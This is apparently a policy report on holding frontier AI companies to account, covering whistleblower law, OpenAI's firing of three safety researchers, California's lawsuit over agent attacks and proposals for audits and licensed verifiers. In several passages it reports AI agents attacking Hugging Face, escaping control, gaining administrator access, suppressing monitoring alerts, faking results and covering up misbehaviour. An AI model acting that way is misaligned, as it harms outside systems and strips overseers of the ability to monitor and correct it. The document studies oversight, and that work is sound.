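| | California (SB 53) | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, with more for those in safety roles | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of SB 53; for safety staff, catastrophic danger too | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal AI law, security lapses, and substantial and specific dangers |
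| Main protection or remedy | Lawsuit, with attorney's fees for winners | Ban on any unjustified harm that the report triggers | Claims within six years, and no forced arbitration; no cash rewards |

Whistleblower protections are poorly suited to claims about power. Suppose an employee discovers that the chief executive is using an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre the board. SB 53 would protect a report of this only if the conduct also violated SB 53, for example by breaking the company's published safety framework, or created a catastrophic risk. The federal whistleblower bill would require a danger to the public or a breach of federal law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act might offer better protection at a listed company, because it covers employees who report that managers have deceived shareholders.

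### Which companies publish their policies

Three quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem inside their company. A company's rules for handling such reports are therefore important, but outsiders can rarely read them.

In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so after the outcry over its non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral were among those that had not. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still advised companies to publish theirs. SB 53 requires large developers to create a reporting channel and tell staff about their rights, but the public may still not know a company's rules.

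In 2025 none of the major developers published how many reports they received, how long the investigations took, or what happened to the people who made the reports. OpenAI's case shows why that information would be more useful than the policy.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued inside the company for keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what the models are doing. They made the dismissals public a week later, and each described a different reason:

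- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was about how he communicated with METR, without details and with nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.
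- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, she said, and she reported it at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which does not identify the information or the policies.

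The Journal then reported that the dismissals had resulted from a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. The staff suspected that the details had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's investigation.

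Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any with anyone outside OpenAI. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves unclear what she did wrong.

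Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because OpenAI gave three different ones in three meetings that began at the same moment. That is suspicious, but a real inquiry could also find different misconduct by different people and end with everyone's dismissal at once. The leak was about designs that hide a model's reasoning, and the three were among the people who had objected to such designs. An honest leak inquiry would have looked at them early, but so would managers who wanted an excuse to fire them. Balesni himself seemed unsure, writing that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

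To settle the dispute, someone outside OpenAI's management would have needed to hold these records:

- a dated copy of each safety concern, with the names of the managers who received it;
- the permissions that OpenAI gave for talking to METR and Greenblatt, including which apps staff could use;
- a written charge against each researcher that identified the policy and the information;
- the evidence for each charge, including anything from their phones;
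- the treatment of other staff who had used Signal or whom the inquiry had questioned.

OpenAI's account would be much stronger if the evidence included a message with secret design details. The researchers' account would be much stronger if colleagues who had done the same things but never criticised the company kept their jobs. Neither side can recover the messages that disappeared, so neither can use them to show whether there was a leak.

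An anonymous channel of the kind that SB 53 requires would have recorded that someone objected to hidden reasoning, but not that Balesni did, which he would need to prove to show retaliation. A receipt that only the employee can match to the report would solve this. SB 53 may protect the three for telling a director or senior executive about a danger, but it does not protect them for talking to METR or Greenblatt.

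The dismissals may also weaken future audits. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and Wang worries that staff won't tell auditors "what's really going on". Both have an interest in making these claims. Apollo's team at OpenAI could test them by publishing how many employees declined an interview.

Reporting based on unnamed sources has similar problems, since a source chooses what to leak and readers cannot see the rest. It still has a fair record on AI companies. Anthropic's filing confirmed the story about its founders' votes, and the company confirmed the leak of its draft bill. The Astra story has had no such confirmation.

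### What California's lawsuit could compel

Prosecutors can use a subpoena to order a company to provide documents or testimony that no one has volunteered. A state can issue one before it sues. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can use a process called discovery to demand documents, written answers and depositions, which are interviews under oath. A judge, rather than the company, decides disputes about what is relevant, and a witness who lies under oath commits perjury.

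California has tried both a subpoena and a lawsuit. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In its complaint of 16 November, the state described OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Discovery should make that disagreement easier to resolve, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce what is missing and penalise it if it doesn't.

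A complaint is one side's case, and no court has ruled on any of it. Its statements also differ a lot in how well other evidence supports them:

| Statement by the state | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it, and outside investigators studied it | None needed |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state attributes the count to OpenAI | Incident logs, and OpenAI's definition of losing control |
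| OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped | Allegation | Dated alerts, and messages from the staff who saw them |
| OpenAI misled the public about its controls | Allegation | Test settings, drafts of public statements, and depositions |
| OpenAI's culture put growth before safety | Bonta's judgement | Records of safety objections and how managers answered them |

OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Some of the state's other material also came from OpenAI. The Associated Press notes that Bonta relied on the company's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

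The case could reveal much more than METR saw. The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and METR's review did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's internal investigation. The state could demand records of that investigation unless OpenAI's lawyers ran it and can claim legal privilege.

California also sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. The foundation's minutes could show what the safety committee knew before the attack and whether it tried to stop anything. That would be the best evidence yet of whether the foundation's powers work in practice. Discovery has to be relevant to the claims, so it probably wouldn't cover questions about how OpenAI's leaders use its models for commercial or political advantage.

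Courts can reveal facts about power that companies have fought to hide. Testimony in the Google search case showed that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. But the government filed that case in 2020 and did not get a ruling until 2024, and AI models change completely in much less time. California presumes that documents filed with a court are public, though a judge can seal trade secrets. Documents that OpenAI hands over in a lawsuit can stay private if nobody files them, and a settlement could end the case before a trial.

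Lyn (2026) reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* that the attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June for documents on subjects from advertising to its models' tendency to flatter users. The FTC is also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*.

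Congress could move faster than a court. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Politicians choose hearings partly for publicity and may lose interest before reading the documents. But a committee chair can subpoena the records of how OpenAI negotiated METR's access, which Senator Blumenthal could only ask about in his September letter to Altman.

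## What do the people building these checks say is missing?

Subpoenas, lawsuits and leaks usually come after something has gone wrong. Several groups are trying to build checks that run all the time, and none of them thinks the work is nearly finished.

### Too few auditors, and no detailed standard

Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to make outside audits of frontier AI companies routine. In January 2026, he and his colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached only AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2. Anthropic has since given six METR employees more access than AAL-1 requires, but this involves only one evaluator at one company.

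Auditors also lack a detailed standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that AVERI helped found, an early "bronze standard", although AVERI's staff helped write it. A better standard would specify when a company must let auditors see how it trains its models, and whether auditors should do that work on site or on company laptops. Without one, each evaluator has to negotiate these points separately, as Balesni saw evaluators do at OpenAI.

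Companies also have little reason to buy a demanding audit if a cheap one earns the same credit. Brundage wants insurers, business customers and investors to ask for good audits, but he worries that if demand grows too fast, auditors might end up "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit.

AVERI's paper, many of whose contributors are academics at universities including Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, lists the small number of auditors among the most urgent problems. The likely workload supports this concern. A bill now before Congress would require each of the largest developers to be assessed at least every six months, so five such companies would need at least ten assessments a year. METR, one of the best-funded evaluators, has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year, and some covered only one chapter. The bill's drafters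 seem to have expected a shortage, since the requirement would take effect only a year after officials license the first verifier that can take on a client.

More auditors alone would not be enough. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites earlier research that found that AI auditing lacked common standards, guaranteed independence and enforcement power.

### What companies should hand over

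In June 2025, METR set out what it thinks companies should share about risk. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, this includes more information about training and about what internal models can do, even if the company never releases them. METR thought companies might avoid looking for risks they would have to report, and that the information might help competitors. It therefore suggested sharing some of it only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

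Sharing this information only with officials is sensible for safety, but makes it less useful for testing claims about power. If only officials know how far a company's internal model is ahead of its public one, rivals and voters can't tell whether the company has an exclusive advantage.

METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, but METR's team at OpenAI could not query the main model involved.

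A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to allow "NTSB-level access". The NTSB is the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and airlines cannot choose its investigators or set their questions. The reader added that if companies refused, legislators should consider forcing them to allow this access after a severe enough incident. One comment is weak evidence of what experts think, but METR did lack the power the reader described.

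Even with full access, auditors would still rely on a company's records. In separate three-week exercises this year, METR staff tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies should protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. An auditor checking whether an executive had misused a model would need the logs from these same tools.

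The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index argues for stronger government intervention where voluntary disclosure keeps failing. Two of its lowest-scoring subjects, computing power and usage, are also the ones where disclosure would help most to test the market claim.

### Four designs for a permanent check

**Licensed verifiers.** On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Section 112 of the draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI developers under a government licence. It would work in these steps:

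1. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, licenses verifiers that show they are independent of the industry and have adequate methods.
2. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hires one of them within a year, and again every six months.
3. The verifier examines unredacted records, systems and staff. The company may restrict access to protect trade secrets, but the verifier must describe any important restriction in its report.
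4. The verifier reports to the director on whether the company follows the rules and whether its safeguards are good enough.
5. The company has 30 days to tell the director what it will do about any problems, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 10 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. The test also gives companies a reason to overestimate their products' benefits.

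Section 112 lets the government fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to hire a verifier or misreporting the results, but not for getting a bad assessment. The public might not learn of a bad assessment either, because the draft exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and does not require anyone to publish them.

In July the sponsors put a revised scheme into *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The verifier would now send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft that officials had not seen. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and federal or state officials could challenge excessive redactions. The June draft would have revoked a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. The revision adds an exception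 for a verifier that warned about a problem the company then ignored.

Neither text is law. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte.

Insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. An insurer that can exclude AI has little reason to care whether a company has had an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to buy only from frontier companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI, and to require audits for systems used in health and defence. If an insurer charged a developer $10 million a year and took 20 percent off for a good audit, the $2 million saving would cover an AAL-2 audit at AVERI's lower estimate, but probably not an audit at a higher level. Insurers would also ask mainly about losses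 they might have to pay for.

**Government evaluators.** The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The center's testing would still depend on public information or what companies volunteer. The EU's AI Office is much closer to a regulator because it can inspect a model and impose fines without a company's agreement.

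AVERI proposes a board with binding power over the auditors of AI companies. Brundage's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI equivalent would be a nonprofit able to pay more than the government does. The government would approve its standards, and the board could fine auditors or take away their accreditation. Yoshino and Lemos propose a board modelled on Meta's Oversight Board, which would instead review the AI companies' own decisions. Companies would have to respond to the board but would not have to obey it.

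| Design | Who appoints the checker? | Who pays? | Who publishes? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier, June draft | The company, from a licensed list | The company | Nobody has to | A correction plan; referral to prosecutors if a breach of the rules creates an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Licensed verifier, FRONTIER Act | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The company, with redactions | A correction plan; referral to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend a model, if catastrophe is imminent |
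| Insurer or customer audit | The company, or the insurer or customer | Usually the company | Nobody has to | A higher premium, no cover or a lost contract |
| US government evaluator | Officials | Taxpayers | The government, if it chooses | Pressure or advice, but no penalty from the evaluator itself |
| Board over auditors | Not settled | Not settled; fees on listed companies fund the PCAOB | The board | Auditors face fines or lose their accreditation |
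| Board over a company | The board picks its own members | The company, through secure funding | The board, with reasons | The company must respond |

In the designs closest to becoming law, the company still chooses and pays its verifier. The FRONTIER Act bars payments that depend on the result of its separate annual compliance audit, but a verifier with perhaps five possible clients would still lose a large part of its market if one of them left.

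### Would audits become a ritual?

Some scholars think organisations adopt audits because audits look responsible, whether or not they work. Auditors and their clients can both benefit from an appearance of rigour. Nvidia's auditor approved controls that the company later disowned, so an audit can look more rigorous than it is even in a profession with long-established standards.

Burnat and Davidson built a mathematical model of how this happens. If an AI company is selling software to a hospital, for example, the company decides how much to document and how much to spend on preventing harm. The hospital buys only if the documentation meets a minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor the software. If harm occurs, a regulator needs evidence to punish the company.

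The company stops documenting at the minimum, because anything more costs money and creates evidence against it. The hospital would monitor closely if it could use what it found to switch supplier or claim compensation. Once it has built its work around the software, switching is expensive, so it monitors less. The company then faces less risk of punishment and spends less on prevention. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the paperwork is complete and the harm continues. In simplified form, the company's choice is:

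prevention = (penalty ÷ cost of prevention) × (exposure from ordinary evidence + exposure from independent audits)

In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent without any prevention. With high switching costs and no independent audit, it is 37 percent. Easier switching lowers the chance to 27 percent, and then adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero.

A captured audit adds little to the last term. By the same equations, an audit that adds 0.05 to the company's exposure leaves the hospital with a 33 percent chance of harm, even if it can't easily switch. An audit that adds about 0.42 eliminates the harm. But if the penalty is half as large, the audit has to add about 1.02 to eliminate it, so a good audit can fail to prevent harm when the penalty is weak.

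These numbers are illustrative, since Burnat and Davidson did not estimate them from real companies. The model has only one AI company and assumes that independent auditing exists without explaining who would establish it. It is still useful for its main lesson that an audit changes behaviour only if auditors are independent, can see what they need and can publish, and if somebody acts on the findings.

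By those tests, the June draft does well on access and badly on publication. The FRONTIER Act fixes much of the publication problem and adds a stronger response to imminent danger, but it lets companies choose their own verifiers. Its annual compliance audit is at more risk of becoming a ritual, because the auditor compares a company with the company's own safety framework. The bill limits that risk by having officials set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

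An audit can also become a formality once its findings are out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

### Does oversight concentrate power?

Rules can favour companies that can afford lawyers. Burnat and Davidson cite an argument that compliance costs reinforce concentration. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that its heaviest duties apply only to the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

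According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the annual audit applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Licensed verifiers are only for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. If an audit costs $1 million, three years of audits would cost the smallest covered company 0.3 percent of its AI spending. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects small firms but could leave out a dangerous model that somebody learns to train cheaply.

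A harder objection to answer is that the evaluators form a small circle. AVERI's funders include the nonprofit Fathom, which helped draft the licensing scheme; the insurance start-up AI Underwriting Company; and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies. People from Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, METR and Apollo Research contributed to AVERI's paper on audits. Some of the same people are therefore designing the standards, advising on the law, and hoping to do or insure the audits.

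AVERI replies that no single donor provides most of its money, and it does not plan to become a large-scale auditor. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether the verifiers are independent and whether there are enough of them. But if officials apply the independence test strictly, they may disqualify evaluators such as METR that accept free use of the companies' models, while applying it loosely would do little to ensure that verifiers are independent.

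Relying on a few evaluators is also a security risk, because each may hold the secrets of several competitors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information.

**Government control.** The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, and could order a suspension without that official's agreement.

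Recent events make a formal power to suspend AI models worrying. According to Lau and colleagues, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. An administration that informally pressures a chip company might use that power against a developer it disliked.

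The bill's sponsors respond by limiting the orders. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The bill would also bar other federal officials from restricting a model on the same grounds by any other route, which would leave the government less room to improvise. These limits protect reasonably well against a long abuse of the power but less well against a short one, because a developer could lose its lead through even a 45-day suspension at the wrong moment.

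The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the June draft's version of this ban, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which called it "a generational mistake". Politico reported that the version Trahan is now writing would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Companies would then answer to more than one government, and no single official could excuse them from every check.

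### Where the builders disagree

The people designing these checks agree that companies should not mark their own work. They disagree about who should mark it.

Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could improve testing methods, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. The bill also seems to conflict with Fathom's call for accountability, because it protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct. The main penalty for bad work would be losing their licence.

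METR avoids the problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. That works for a few organisations with generous donors, but donations would be an unreliable way to fund assessments if the law required them for every large developer. The bill's approach could grow faster, but assessors would be less independent.

They also differ over the government's role. Brundage thinks requiring official approval before each release will "rarely if ever" suit AI, and prefers a nonprofit overseer with public backing. The FRONTIER Act gives the oversight role to a Commerce Department official. The nonprofit could probably recruit better technical staff, but voters could more easily hold an official responsible.

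### Do any of the designs cover power?

Nearly all of this work is about safety and security. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual federal report on competition among verifiers, but not among AI developers. None of the designs would trace a company's lobbying to the text of a law.

The bill comes close to addressing the control claim. A private developer would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or has in the past five years. For a listed company, the threshold is a 50 percent interest. If these thresholds count ownership and not votes, they would miss Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and the founders of Anthropic, whose votes far exceed their shares.

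On the capability claim, the verifiers would have to consider a company's internal use of its models, but only when assessing catastrophic risk. Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Forethought expects secret loyalties to become much easier to plant at that stage, so those audits could produce useful evidence even if their purpose is safety.

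Burnat and Davidson's model helps explain why access alone would not settle questions about internal power. If a chief executive uses an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre the board without breaking any rule, the penalty is zero, so in their equation even a perfect audit prevents nothing. Publicity might still have some effect. A verifier would already have access to many of the necessary records, so Congress could require it to publish who can use unreleased models without approval or logging. The company's board or a court could then decide whether the company's rules were acceptable.
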